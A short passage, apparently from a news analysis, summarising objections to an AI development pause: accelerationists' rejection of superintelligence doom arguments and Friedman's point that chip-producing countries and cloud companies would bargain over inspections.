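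Other opponents reject the reason for a pause. Semafor reports that AI accelerationists, who want faster development, dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. For them, a longer warning has little value, and a pause postpones the benefits of better AI. Friedman's criticism doesn't depend on that view. Even if inspectors could count every chip, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the cloud companies would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits before agreeing to inspections.
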